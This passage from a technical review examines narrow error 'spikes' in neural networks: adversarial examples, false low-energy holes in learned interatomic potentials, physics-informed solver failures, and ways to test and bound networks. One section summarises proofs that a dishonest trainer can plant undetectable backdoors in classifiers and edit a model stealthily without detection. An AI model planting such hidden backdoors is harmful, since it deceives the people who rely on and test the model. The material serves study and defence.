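Adcock and Dexter's double-precision runs also changed the loss tolerance and the length of training, so they do not isolate the effect of precision. A cleaner test of whether rounding during training causes spikes would train networks in both precisions from the same starting weights, on the same samples and to the same tolerance, and count the spikes. It would need to be repeated from many starting weights, since even a tiny difference in rounding can make two training runs produce different networks.

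## Whether adversarial examples are spikes, and spikes put in on purpose

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, without changing the correct answer, so that a model gets it wrong. Usually the input is a photograph that looks the same to a person after the change but gets a different label from an image classifier. Most of the evidence suggests that these errors belong to very large regions of errors, not narrow spikes. They resemble spikes because the model goes from right to wrong over a very short distance, but a large region of errors can also be that close to an input the model gets right.

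Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network give it a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. An exact search is impractical, so they used an approximate one, which succeeded on every image they tried. In small networks that read handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of about 1 per pixel made the digits hard for a person to read, yet the classifier still got half of them right.

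### Rare pockets or broad regions

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by sampling at random around an image. They suggested that the pockets might be too rare to appear in a test set, yet dense like the rational numbers among the reals, so that nearly every test image has one nearby. They offered this only as a possible explanation and wrote that they did not know how often adversarial examples occur.

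The comparison with the rational numbers cannot be literally true. If adversarial examples were dense, there would be some arbitrarily close to every input. But a network's scores vary continuously, so if the correct class has a strictly higher score than the others at some input, it also has the highest score everywhere within some distance of that input. A weaker version could be true, in which narrow pockets of adversarial examples lie near most inputs but not arbitrarily near, and it amounts to a claim about spikes. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) object that the proposal includes no mechanism by which training would create the pockets.

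Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Take a linear classifier that multiplies each of 784 pixels by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, and each pixel may change by 0.05. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by

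784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.92.

If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically moves by only 0.14, which is smaller by a factor of √784 = 28. This factor grows with the number of pixels, so many changes too small to notice can add up to a large effect if someone chooses their signs.

Adversarial examples do not require spikes. A linear classifier has no spikes, since its score changes at the same rate everywhere, but it can still be fooled. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one that distinguishes 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 percent to 99 percent when they changed each pixel by 0.25 in the most damaging direction, which visibly altered the digits but left them readable. Experiments are needed to determine whether adversarial examples in deep networks arise in the same way.

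### Tests on trained classifiers

A narrow pocket and a broad region lead to different predictions about what happens near an adversarial example:

| Test | Narrow pocket | Broad region |
|---|---|---|
| Move further in the same direction | The error soon disappears | The error persists |
| Add random noise to the adversarial example | Most noisy copies get the right label | Most noisy copies stay wrong |
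| Show it to a separately trained network | Usually right | Often wrong |

Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a 4 along a single adversarial direction and plotted the network's scores for all ten digits. The scores changed along nearly straight lines, and the network kept giving wrong labels over a wide range of distances. This plot covers only one image, but an experiment by Szegedy and colleagues gives similar evidence for many. They enlarged adversarial changes from about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, and the network they had designed the changes for still misclassified every digit. If the errors had been in pockets much narrower than the added distance, the larger changes would have overshot them.

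In the same experiment, Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of the training digits. At their original size, the changes designed for one network misled a network trained on the other half 5.9 percent of the time, not far above the 2.4 percent for random noise of about the same size. With the changes enlarged to 0.1 per pixel, the rate was 43 percent, against 2.7 percent for noise. Across all four pairings of networks trained on different halves, the rate at this larger size ranged from 22 to 50 percent. A spike left over from one network's starting weights, or an overshoot between two of its training samples, would be unlikely to appear in the same place in the other network. Broad regions whose edges differ slightly between networks explain both results, because the smallest successful change only just crosses the edge in one network, while a larger change often crosses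 it in both.

Networks also tend to make the same mistake as one another. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a linear classifier adversarial examples designed for a deep network. When both models got an example wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 percent of the time. The figure was 54.3 percent for a classifier whose units respond only near particular points. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that linear behaviour does not explain all of the shared mistakes.

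They also averaged the outputs of twelve networks trained from different random seeds, which would reduce a spike that occurs in only one network to a twelfth of its height. Yet input changes designed against one network still made the averaged output wrong 87.9 percent of the time, compared with 91.1 percent for changes designed against all twelve.

The main evidence on whether random noise undoes adversarial examples is theoretical. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) conclude that adding such noise to an adversarial example is very unlikely to restore the correct label. Suppose an image has 3,072 pixel values, the boundary between two labels is flat, and the adversarial example lies past the boundary by a fifth of the original image's distance from it. Noise five times as long as the original image's distance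 would bring the example back across the boundary only about 1 percent of the time, but would carry it out of any pocket much narrower than the noise is long. Adding noise is an informative test only for examples some way past the boundary, because an example exactly on it would return about half the time. Sutton and colleagues note that ordinary changes in real environments can undo adversarial examples, and suggest that these changes affect classifiers differently from random noise.

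### Errors under noise and the distance to the nearest error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, asked whether adversarial examples are closer than one would expect from a classifier's errors on noisy images. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each pixel value. If the errors lie beyond a flat boundary, and noise causes an error with probability μ, the distance to the boundary is

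d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 percent, d is about 0.23. In an image with 3,072 pixel values, the noise itself has a length of about 5.5, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy image.

They compared this prediction with the nearest errors they could find by gradient search, which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the loss. They tested networks trained on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including some trained on noisy or adversarial images. For most test images, the distance to the nearest error found was close to the prediction. In one ImageNet example, the network labeled 0.1 percent of noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189.

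In a two-dimensional slice through that image, the error from the search and an error from random noise lay in one connected region with a nearly straight edge. Some other slices were more complicated. The same image had another error, labeled "indri", at a distance of only 0.024. If that error lay beyond a flat boundary, 38 percent of the noisy copies would get that label. Ford and colleagues do not report the actual share, so this error could belong to a much smaller region than the first.

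Their comparison for noisy images is more general because it uses a theorem that holds for error regions of any shape. Among all regions that noise reaches with the same probability, the region beyond a flat boundary leaves the typical noisy image farthest from an error. If the same probability were divided among many scattered pockets, errors would be closer to most noisy images. For all five networks they tested, they measured distances near the theorem's maximum, which is evidence against scattered pockets.

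The relationship between resistance to small changes and accuracy under Gaussian noise can fail for clean images. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small changes, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise was 78.2 percent, compared with 96.9 percent for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the adversarially trained network not behaving linearly near its inputs.

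Gradient search can miss an isolated ReLU bump, because the bump does not affect the slopes outside it. The measured distances are to errors found by following a slope, and the nearest error could be closer. Experiments with adversarial examples are therefore good evidence that the errors found this way are not narrow spikes, but little evidence about whether the same networks also have isolated spikes.

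### How random noise can miss a large region

In n dimensions, a random change of length δ typically moves an input only about δ/√n towards or away from a given boundary. For an input with 3,072 pixel values, a random change ten times as long as the shortest adversarial one typically covers only 18 percent of the distance to the boundary. Random changes can therefore miss the errors almost every time, even if everything beyond the boundary is an error. They miss a spike, by contrast, because it takes up so little volume.

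Sutton and colleagues prove a limit on how often a random change crosses a flat boundary. If the boundary is a distance ε away and the changes are uniform in a ball of radius δ, the probability is at most

½ · (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

They also measured this with trained image classifiers. For each image on which an attack succeeded, they made 2,000 random changes at each of several sizes and recorded whether any caused an error. The sizes in the table are multiples of the smallest adversarial change they found for that image.

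| Test images | Pixel values | Attack succeeds | Random error, up to 2 times | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion MNIST | 784 | 53% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet (ResNet50) | 150,528 | 94% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |

(The first three rows are medians over many two-class problems. The random error rates are shares of the images on which an attack succeeded.)

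The error rates are low for moderate noise, as the theory predicts, but far above the theoretical limit for larger noise. For CIFAR-10, with random changes ten times the size of the adversarial one, the limit is about one error in ten million changes. At that rate, 2,000 changes should produce an error for at most 0.02 percent of images, but they did so for 41 percent. Curved boundaries, or boundaries in several directions, could explain some of the difference. The attacks may also have missed the smallest adversarial change. If it were half the recorded size, the limit would rise to about one in 100.

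None of these explanations supports a single narrow spike, because random changes would land in one even less often than they would cross a flat boundary at the same distance. The other 59 percent of CIFAR-10 images provide no evidence either way, since both a flat boundary and a spike would usually produce no errors in 2,000 tries.

Random noise can reveal adversarial errors if the data come close enough to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues analyse two classes that each fill half of an n-dimensional ball, with a gap between the flat faces. With no gap, a typical point lies only about 1/√n from the boundary, which is similar to the distance random noise moves it in that direction. The chance of an error then stays above zero however large n is. With a fixed gap, the chance of an error shrinks exponentially as n grows. A classifier with a clear margin around its data can therefore look more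 stable under random testing than it is under attack.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that researchers have not reached a consensus on why adversarial examples exist, and have found no strong defence that works universally. Tanay and Griffin argue that the linear account is insufficient, and that the boundary is instead tilted so that it passes close to the data in directions in which the data vary little. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) cites experiments against the linear account in which linear classifiers were not always vulnerable. Neither objection supports the idea that adversarial examples lie in narrow pockets, because a tilted boundary can still have a large region of errors beyond it.

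Another line of work attributes adversarial examples to the geometry of high-dimensional data. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves for a synthetic dataset that the error rate sets an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest error, whatever the model. For example, on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a cap containing one thousandth of the surface lies within about 0.14 of half of all points. A classifier whose errors fill that cap is 99.9 percent accurate, but half of all inputs are still within about 0.14 of an error.

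How far such results apply to real images depends on how the images are distributed. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews a proof that even a perfect classifier has adversarial examples if the inputs come from the unit cube and no class is too concentrated. It also cites a proof that adversarial examples can be avoided if each class is concentrated in a small enough part of the input space. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) notes that the geometric and linear accounts are not necessarily mutually exclusive.

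A third explanation attributes the errors to places where there are no samples, which makes it more relevant to hidden spikes. Realistic images occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel values, and this part is often called the data manifold. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) studied a controlled image task with nearly unlimited training data. They found adversarial errors almost everywhere, but 90 percent fewer when they restricted the changes to the manifold. Most of the errors were therefore in places that neither training nor ordinary testing covers. Such places can be very large, so the result does not imply narrow spikes. The explanation is also only partial, because *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* cites earlier work that also found adversarial examples on the manifold.

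Experiments have given mixed results on whether training on noisy images helps. Kindermans and Staats found an effect similar to the 90 percent reduction, and Ford and colleagues found a moderate improvement. Sutton and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 even large noise did not significantly reduce vulnerability, though it sharply reduced accuracy. Random noise rarely moves an image in a harmful direction, so the better result on the controlled task may be due to its unusually large supply of training data.

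### Spikes put in on purpose

Someone who controls a network can give it errors that are both rare and close to ordinary inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank checks the classifier on applications it has kept back. A dishonest firm could deliver a classifier that passes this check but contains a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that makes it approve any application after a slight change that only the firm knows how to make.

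Goldwasser and colleagues prove two main results. Both assume a dishonest trainer, an observer with realistic limits on computing power, and, as is standard in cryptography, that certain problems are too hard to solve in practice.

- Any classifier can have a backdoored version that an observer cannot distinguish from the original by querying it. The observer cannot feasibly find even one input on which the two differ, so their test accuracy is practically the same.
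- For certain simple types of network, including one with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, the backdoor remains undetectable even if the observer has all the weights and the training data.

Like the pockets that Szegedy and colleagues imagined, the planted errors are extremely rare among ordinary inputs, yet there is one near every input. They can make it impossible to certify robustness by examining a finished classifier. If a method for training perfectly robust classifiers could be undetectably backdoored, no efficient test could distinguish its robust classifiers from backdoored ones with an adversarial example near every input. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that the type of backdoor in their first result can persist through further gradient descent.

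Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021), in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, study an attacker who edits a trained model to change its output on one chosen input without changing its outputs on a secret validation set. They assume that the attacker knows roughly the size of the validation set and the spread of the model's internal representations, and that suitable inputs exist. Under these conditions, they prove that the edit can succeed with high probability, and that changing a single unit can be enough. The guarantee covers only a fixed set of test inputs, whereas the first result of Goldwasser and colleagues covers any test that an observer could feasibly run with queries.

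These theorems show that networks can have errors that ordinary testing will not reveal. They do not show that ordinary training produces such errors, because in each case a person designs the change to escape detection. Gradient descent on the training loss does not optimize for escaping detection, for placing an error near every input, or for giving the weights the special structure on which the cryptographic proofs depend.

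An accidental spike needs much less than this. It can be an undisguised leftover feature in one part of the input space, and someone who inspects the weights might find it. How often training leaves such features has to be measured, because it can't be derived from a theorem about deliberate design.

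## Errors in scientific models and when a model's output is optimised

When scientists and engineers use a network to find the arrangement of atoms with the lowest energy or the design with the highest score, they can accidentally search for the network's errors, as an attacker does on purpose. A rare error therefore matters far more in such a search than when inputs arrive at random.

### Random use and optimisation

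Suppose a network has a spike in a region that a random input has a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting. The chance that N independent random inputs hit it at least once is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^N.

| Queries | Expected hits | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.1 percent |
| 200 million | 0.2 | 18 percent |
| 33 billion | 33 | practically certain |

However many queries there are, the failure rate stays at one in a billion, and each failure usually spoils only one answer.

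Now suppose an engineer draws a million random designs and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. If the predicted scores inside the spike are higher than all others, the engineer keeps a wrong design whenever at least one of the million lands in the spike. This happens in about one in 1,000 searches, a million times the error rate under random use.

Gradient ascent, which follows the gradient in search of the highest score, can miss an isolated spike, just as the searches for adversarial examples can. But it can find a broad region of overestimated scores even from a distant starting point.

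Simulations at a fixed temperature also favour low energies. Over a long enough run, the time a system spends in a state of energy E is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, kT is about 0.026 electronvolts (eV). If a false low-energy region takes up one billionth of the space and lies 0.54 eV below an otherwise flat surface, the system will spend as much time there as everywhere else combined. If the region is 1 eV deep, the system will spend about 60 million times as long there as everywhere else combined.

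### False low-energy holes in molecular models

Chemists can calculate the energy of a group of atoms from quantum mechanics, usually with density functional theory, but this is slow. In *Optimal Autonomous MLIP Dataset Building* (Fletcher, Bartók and Pártay, 2025), one calculation for 16 magnesium atoms took about 70 processor-hours. Many researchers therefore train a model on a few thousand such calculations and use it to predict energies in simulations. Such a model can have holes, which are regions of atomic arrangements where the predicted energy is far too low.

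Fletcher and colleagues looked for holes with nested sampling, which starts with many random arrangements of atoms. It repeatedly discards the one with the highest enthalpy (energy plus a pressure term) and replaces it with a randomly altered copy of another, so the set moves towards lower enthalpy. A typical run needs about 100 million energy evaluations. Once one arrangement falls into a hole, its descendants dominate the rest of the run.

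Atoms overlap in the arrangements inside a hole, so the quantum calculation usually fails for them, and Fletcher and colleagues could not simply add them to the training data. They used a committee of models and rejected any move for which the standard deviation of the committee's energy predictions exceeded 0.0625 eV per atom. This stopped the search near the edge of a hole, where the arrangements were still physically possible.

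The researchers began with 1,100 training arrangements generated with an older, simpler energy formula. In the first round with the learned model, they added the final arrangement from each of 39 pressures. In the second round, only one of the 39 runs stopped because of high disagreement, and they added 2,801 arrangements. The disagreement in that round had reached about 10 eV per atom without the limit. After retraining, it peaked at about 0.1 eV per atom even with the limit removed. They added another 390 arrangements in the third round, and later sampling found no more holes. They stress that others may remain, which a finer search, a larger group of atoms or a more flexible model might reveal.

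These holes were mostly extrapolation errors. Most of the arrangements with high disagreement had atoms unphysically close together, unlike anything in the training data. The model was also linear in its adjustable coefficients, not a neural network, so the study is evidence about how simulations find errors but not about spikes in networks.

*Machine-learned interatomic potential for titanium carbide MXenes* (2026) describes a similar repair. An early version of its model produced unphysical carbon clusters, dense and very stable, in high-temperature simulations. After further rounds of training, the same clusters relaxed into hollow, fullerene-like cages, which are physically reasonable. The success of the extra data suggests that the early model had too little data of this kind, but does not show how wide the hole was. *A practical guide to machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025)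 recommends retraining on atomic arrangements from just before a simulation becomes unstable, and notes that this typically takes no more than five rounds.

A polynomial model of tungsten had holes that are harder to explain as extrapolation. *Regularised Atomic Body-Ordered Permutation-Invariant Polynomials for the Construction of Interatomic Potentials* (2019) found them in the part of the energy that depends on groups of three atoms. Some occurred where the angle between the atoms was large, but others were at moderate angles near the lowest-energy structure, a region that training data usually cover well. This does not establish that there were training samples on every side of those holes.

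Diffusion Monte Carlo, a method for calculating a molecule's lowest quantum energy, is another way to search for holes. It follows thousands of copies of the molecule, called walkers. At each step it moves the atoms at random, removes some walkers with high energy and duplicates some with low energy. With a commonly used step size, a walker in a hole 2.7 eV below the reference energy becomes an average of 1.65 walkers after one step. If they all stayed in the hole and the reference energy did not change, that one walker would become about 22,000 after 20 steps.

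This search is more likely to miss very narrow holes. At that step size, a hydrogen atom typically moves about 0.03 ångströms in each direction per step, so the copies would soon leave a hole much narrower than that. *Neural Network Potentials for Chemistry* (2022) describes a variant that uses artificially small masses to make the moves larger and find holes sooner. The review attributes holes to insufficient data in specific regions.

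Käser and Meuwly (2021), in *Transfer Learned Potential Energy Surfaces*, ran such a search on a neural network for formic acid. The network's average energy error was only 0.007 kcal/mol, but they measured it on just 44 held-out structures. The simulations, run partly to look for holes, used about 33 billion energy evaluations. For pairs of formic acid molecules, the simulations gave a lowest vibrational energy of 43.741 kcal/mol, close to the 43.885 from a different method. A deep hole that trapped many walkers would have lowered this value. However, each walker moves only a short way at a time, so the evaluations were not independent, and the result is weaker evidence against narrow spikes than the earlier table would suggest.

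*Assessing PIP and sGDML Potential Energy Surfaces for H3O2-* (2024) also found no holes in two learned surfaces, neither of them a neural network, in about three billion evaluations of each.

### Solvers for differential equations

A physics-informed neural network can have a small average residual and still be far from the solution of its equation. Wang and colleagues proved this for the L2 loss on some control problems. They also trained networks on control problems with 100 and 250 variables, for which a formula gives the exact solution. With the usual L2 loss, the average relative error was 3.47 percent for 100 variables and 6.74 percent for 250. In a two-dimensional slice through one solution, the error exceeded 0.13 over most of the area. The experiments show broad error rather than narrow spikes, and a few random comparisons with the exact solution would have revealed it.

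Wang and colleagues then moved the training points towards where residuals were large before each update of the weights. This reduced the average errors to 0.27 and 0.95 percent. Directly minimising the L16 loss, which gives more weight to large residuals, worked less well and gave an error of 113 percent with 100 variables. They attribute this to the difficulty of training with such a loss.

A simpler equation shows when a small average residual can hide a spike. Poisson's equation requires the sum of a function's second derivatives to equal a given function. Suppose a network's output is the exact solution plus a smooth bump of height 1 and width w. The bump's second derivatives are about 1/w², and it occupies a volume of about w^d in d dimensions. Ignoring constant factors, the average squared residual is therefore

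(1/w²)² · w^d = w^(d−4).

For a spike 0.01 wide, the average residual is about 100 with three variables but 10⁻¹² with ten. A sufficiently small average residual rules out such a spike when there are three variables or fewer. With five or more, the average residual shrinks as the spike narrows, while the worst-case error stays at 1.

Guarantees for these solvers often concern average error as well. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) reviews a guarantee for a problem with fixed boundary values. In it, the true loss controls an averaged measure of the solution's error, not the worst-case error. The guarantee also assumes that training finds the network with the lowest loss on the sampled points.

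A solver only estimates the average residual from a finite set of points. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) calls the difference between this estimate and the true average a quadrature error, meaning an error in approximating an integral. *On the convergence of PINNs* (Doumèche, Biau and Boyer, 2023) shows that this difference can be arbitrarily large. It gives examples in which the loss at the sampled points approaches its minimum while the network's derivatives grow without limit between those points.

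A single tanh unit is enough to illustrate the problem. Take the equation u′(x) = 0 on the interval from 0 to 1, with u(0) = 0, so that the solution is zero everywhere. A solver checks the residual at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Consider the network

u(x) = (1 + tanh(10,000 · (x − 0.505))) / 2.

The solution rises from almost 0 to almost 1 between the points at 0.50 and 0.51. The residual is below 10⁻³⁹ at every point the solver checks, but the average squared residual over the whole interval is about 3,333. The spike in the residual is about 0.0004 wide, so a hundred new random points would have about a 4 percent chance of revealing it. Yet the solution is wrong by 1 on almost half the interval.

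This is the clearest example in this section of a narrow feature among the samples. It shows that such a network can have a low training loss, but not that training usually produces one. Doumèche and colleagues prove that a penalty on the weights prevents this kind of overfitting if the penalty decreases slowly enough as the number of points grows. *Estimates on the generalization error of Physics Informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (2020) bounds the solution's error when the training error is low and there are enough points, but the bound includes constants that depend on the trained network. A network as steep as the one above could make those constants too large for the bound to be useful.

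### Designs optimised against a learned score

Engineers use offline model-based optimisation when they have a fixed set of designs with measured scores and cannot test new ones during the search. They train a network to predict the score, then look for a design that maximises the prediction. *Design-Bench* (2022), which presents test problems including drug molecules and robot bodies, warns that this generally leads to designs that are unlike the data and "fool" the network into predicting a high score. Staying close to the data avoids many of these errors, but the best designs usually lie at the edge of the data or beyond it.

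Most accounts describe the problem as one of extrapolation. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Optimization of Ensembles for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2023) explains that when designs have many variables, the valid ones occupy a thin part of the space, and overestimated scores lead the search out of it. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025), a review, also places the danger in extrapolated regions and calls the result "objective (or reward) hacking". *RoMA* (Yu, Ahn and colleagues, 2021) describes the troublesome inputs only as ones whose score the network greatly overestimates, a description that could also cover spikes among the samples.

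A network can overestimate the design it scores highest even without a spike there, because the search selects for positive errors. Suppose a million designs have the same true score, and the network's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The network will overestimate the design with the highest prediction by about 0.49 on average. To distinguish this effect from a spike, a researcher would have to evaluate both the network and the true score at closely spaced designs around that design.

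*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) uses the search for better designs to correct the network during training. It runs gradient ascent from designs in the data and lowers the network's predictions at the designs this finds. Lowering them too much can make the network underestimate good designs within the data. The method targets errors that gradient ascent can reach, so it may not correct an isolated spike.

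### A network without large errors in a million tests

Some scientific networks have shown no sign of spikes even in large tests. Bianchio (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Bandpass Integration of Complex SEDs with Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict how much light from interstellar dust a telescope's detector will record. The exact calculation multiplies the dust's spectrum by the detector's sensitivity at each frequency and adds up the results. Astronomers may have to repeat it thousands of times for each of millions of pixels.

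The harder of two test cases had nine inputs. Bianchio trained four networks on about 8.4 million evenly spread points and tested them on about 1.05 million others. The most accurate network had three hidden layers and 3,265 weights and biases. Its maximum relative error was 0.08 percent, below the 0.1 percent limit that one widely used analysis program generally sets.

Bianchio nevertheless prefers the 99.9th percentile as a summary of accuracy, because a few outliers can distort the maximum. This is reasonable for comparing networks, but the percentile leaves out the worst 1,000 or so of the million test points, where a spike would show up. In a map of 200 million pixels, 0.1 percent is 200,000 pixels. The maximum is therefore more informative for a user who needs every pixel to be accurate.

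The easier case had three inputs and a test grid of 125,000 points. The maximum error was three to six times the median for all four networks, two of which used the ReLU. In the smooth-target experiment of Berner and colleagues, the worst-case error was 68 times the average.

Two features of the nine-input problem make spikes less likely. The target is smooth, because summing over many frequencies evens out abrupt changes. The network also had about 2,600 training points per weight, whereas Adcock and Dexter's network with a spike had hundreds of weights per training point.

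The test still does not rule out a spike. Even if the test points had been random, a million of them could only have limited larger errors to about three in a million inputs, as calculated earlier. In a map of 200 million pixels with inputs spread in the same way, nearly 600 pixels could still have such errors. Bianchio also tested a range roughly 10 percent narrower than the training range. If each of the nine sides was 10 percent shorter, the test covered only 39 percent of the training volume and left out the edges, where networks are often least accurate.

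## Testing for spikes, bounding them and preventing them

A tester can look for spikes by evaluating a network at many points, or can use its weights to prove a limit on its output over the whole domain. Both take a lot of computation when the network has many input variables. Some training methods reduce localised errors, and some restrict the network so tightly that it cannot produce a tall, narrow spike.

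### What random tests can establish

Suppose a tester counts any error above 0.1 as a failure and draws n independent random inputs from the distribution that future inputs will follow. If a share p of that distribution fails, all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn). This probability drops to 5 percent when pn is about 3. If every test passes, the tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that

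p < 3/n.

If n random tests all pass, the share of inputs that fail is at most about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. A thousand passes therefore limit the share to about 3 in 1,000, and limiting it to one in a billion takes about three billion passes. For 99 percent confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. If exactly one test fails, the 95 percent limit is about 4.7/n.

The rule doesn't limit the size of the errors in the failing region. If the tester can separately prove that no error exceeds H, the average error is at most 0.1 + 3H/n. With a million tests and an H of 100, the failing region adds at most 0.0003 to the average.

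The rule also requires new test points after any repair, because the engineer has then fitted the network to the old ones.

### Gradient search

Once a test point has landed on a spike, gradient search with small enough steps can climb from there to the peak. This is useful because the error at a random point on the spike is usually much smaller than the worst error. With ten inputs, for example, the average height of a cone-shaped spike over its base is only one eleventh of its peak.

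The search is much less useful for finding a spike surrounded by a flat region, because no slope leads to it. For the triangular spike with a base of 0.0001, only about one random start in 10,000 lands on the spike. That is no better than random testing, and each start takes many evaluations. Even a start that lands on the spike can fail if the steps are too long. The slope is 20,000, so a step of 0.001 times the gradient moves the input by 20, far outside the domain.

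Someone who has the weights can instead use gradient ascent to increase the input to a hidden unit that is off at every sample. That input can have a slope even where the unit's output is flat. For the bump of Berner and colleagues with ten inputs, a half-width of 0.1 and its centre in the middle of the domain, a random starting point lands inside the bump with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. But the input to the unit that forms the bump rises towards the centre from every point whose coordinates all exceed 0.4, and about 0.6 percent of random starting points meet that condition.

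This advantage depends on the simplified hats, which keep falling on one side. If the network used three-unit hats, which level off on both sides, only about one starting point in ten million would lead to the centre.

### A Lipschitz bound and a grid

A proof has to cover the inputs between the test points. The simplest one combines a grid with a Lipschitz constant K, measured here against the largest change in any single input. Divide each axis of the unit cube into pieces of length h, and evaluate the network f at the centre g of each cell. An input x in that cell differs from g by at most h/2 in every coordinate, so

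|f(x) − f(g)| ≤ K · h/2.

To keep this margin below τ, the tester needs K/(2τ) pieces along each axis and therefore (K/(2τ))^d evaluations in d dimensions. For a margin of 0.1, the counts are:

| Lipschitz constant | Points with 2 inputs | Points with 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,500 | 10¹⁷ |
| 100 | 250,000 | 10²⁷ |

At a billion evaluations per second, the smaller ten-input grid would take about three years and the larger one about 30 billion years. Choosing the points more cleverly would not remove this growth, because the packing argument for steep functions shows that at least that many points are needed.

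Random tests can also limit the height of a spike if the tester knows a Lipschitz constant K for the error itself. A peak that rises far above the tolerance must then have a wide region of failures around it, and the 3/n rule limits how much of the domain that region can fill. If inputs are spread evenly over the unit cube, no error can exceed the tolerance by more than

K · (3/n)^(1/d),

with 95 percent confidence. With a million passes and K = 10, this excess is 0.017 for two inputs but 2.8 for ten.

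The larger the Lipschitz constant, the looser the bound. Multiplying the stretching factors of the layers gives a constant that is valid everywhere but often far too large, because the product doesn't account for slopes that cancel. Gründler and colleagues avoid this by bounding the derivatives in each small box of the input space, which gives a local constant guaranteed to hold there.

### Interval bounds on a small network

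Interval arithmetic bounds a network's output over a whole box of inputs. It replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and carries both through the layers. A positive weight multiplies both limits, a negative weight also swaps them, and the ReLU applies to each limit separately.

The spike that fell between six samples in an earlier example makes a good test. With an output weight of 2, the network is

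f(x) = 2 · ReLU(10 · ReLU(x − 0.4) − 20 · ReLU(x − 0.5) + 10 · ReLU(x − 0.6) − 0.5).

Its highest output is 1, at x = 0.5. For the whole interval from 0 to 1, the calculation gives:

| Quantity | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 0.4) | 0 | 0.6 |
| ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| ReLU(x − 0.6) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Input to the second-layer unit | −10.5 | 9.5 |
| Output | 0 | 19 |

The upper limit of 19 is correct but far too high. The calculation treats the three units as if they could vary independently, so it combines the largest value of the first unit (at x = 1) with the smallest value of the second (at x = 0.5 or below).

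Smaller boxes leave less room for such impossible combinations. If the tester splits the interval into equal boxes and takes the highest upper limit among them, the bound approaches the true maximum of 1:

| Boxes | Highest upper limit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19 |
| 4 | 9 |
| 16 | 2.25 |
| 64 | 1.31 |
| 1,024 | 1.02 |

With 64 boxes, the limits also prove that the output is exactly zero everywhere to the right of 0.6, so there is no second spike there. Evaluating the network at the corners of the suspicious boxes gives 1 at x = 0.5, so the remaining spike is real. A practical verifier splits only the boxes whose limits are still too high.

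Halving a box along every axis produces 4 smaller boxes when the network has two inputs and 1,024 when it has ten. With ten inputs, dividing every axis into 64 pieces, as in this example, would produce about 10¹⁸ boxes. Splitting selectively greatly reduces the number of boxes when most of the domain is easy to bound, but the number can still be unmanageable.

### Certified norms of trained networks

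Gründler and colleagues turn such boxes into guaranteed limits on a network's average size. Their method, AdaQuad, works as follows:

1. In each box, it computes a lower and an upper limit on the absolute value of the output raised to the power p.
2. It multiplies both by the box's volume and adds up the results, which gives limits on the integral and therefore on the Lp norm.
3. It selects the boxes with the widest gaps between their limits, until these account for a chosen share of the total gap, and splits them.

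If the selected boxes account for half of the total gap and splitting halves their contribution, the total falls by at least a quarter per round. After 30 rounds, it is at most about 0.0002 of its starting value. Later rounds take more computation because there are more boxes.

If the same units of a ReLU network are active at every corner of a box, the network is linear throughout that box, and the program can take a shortcut by integrating it exactly. The check needs 2^d corners for d inputs, which again takes little compute for two inputs but a lot for many.

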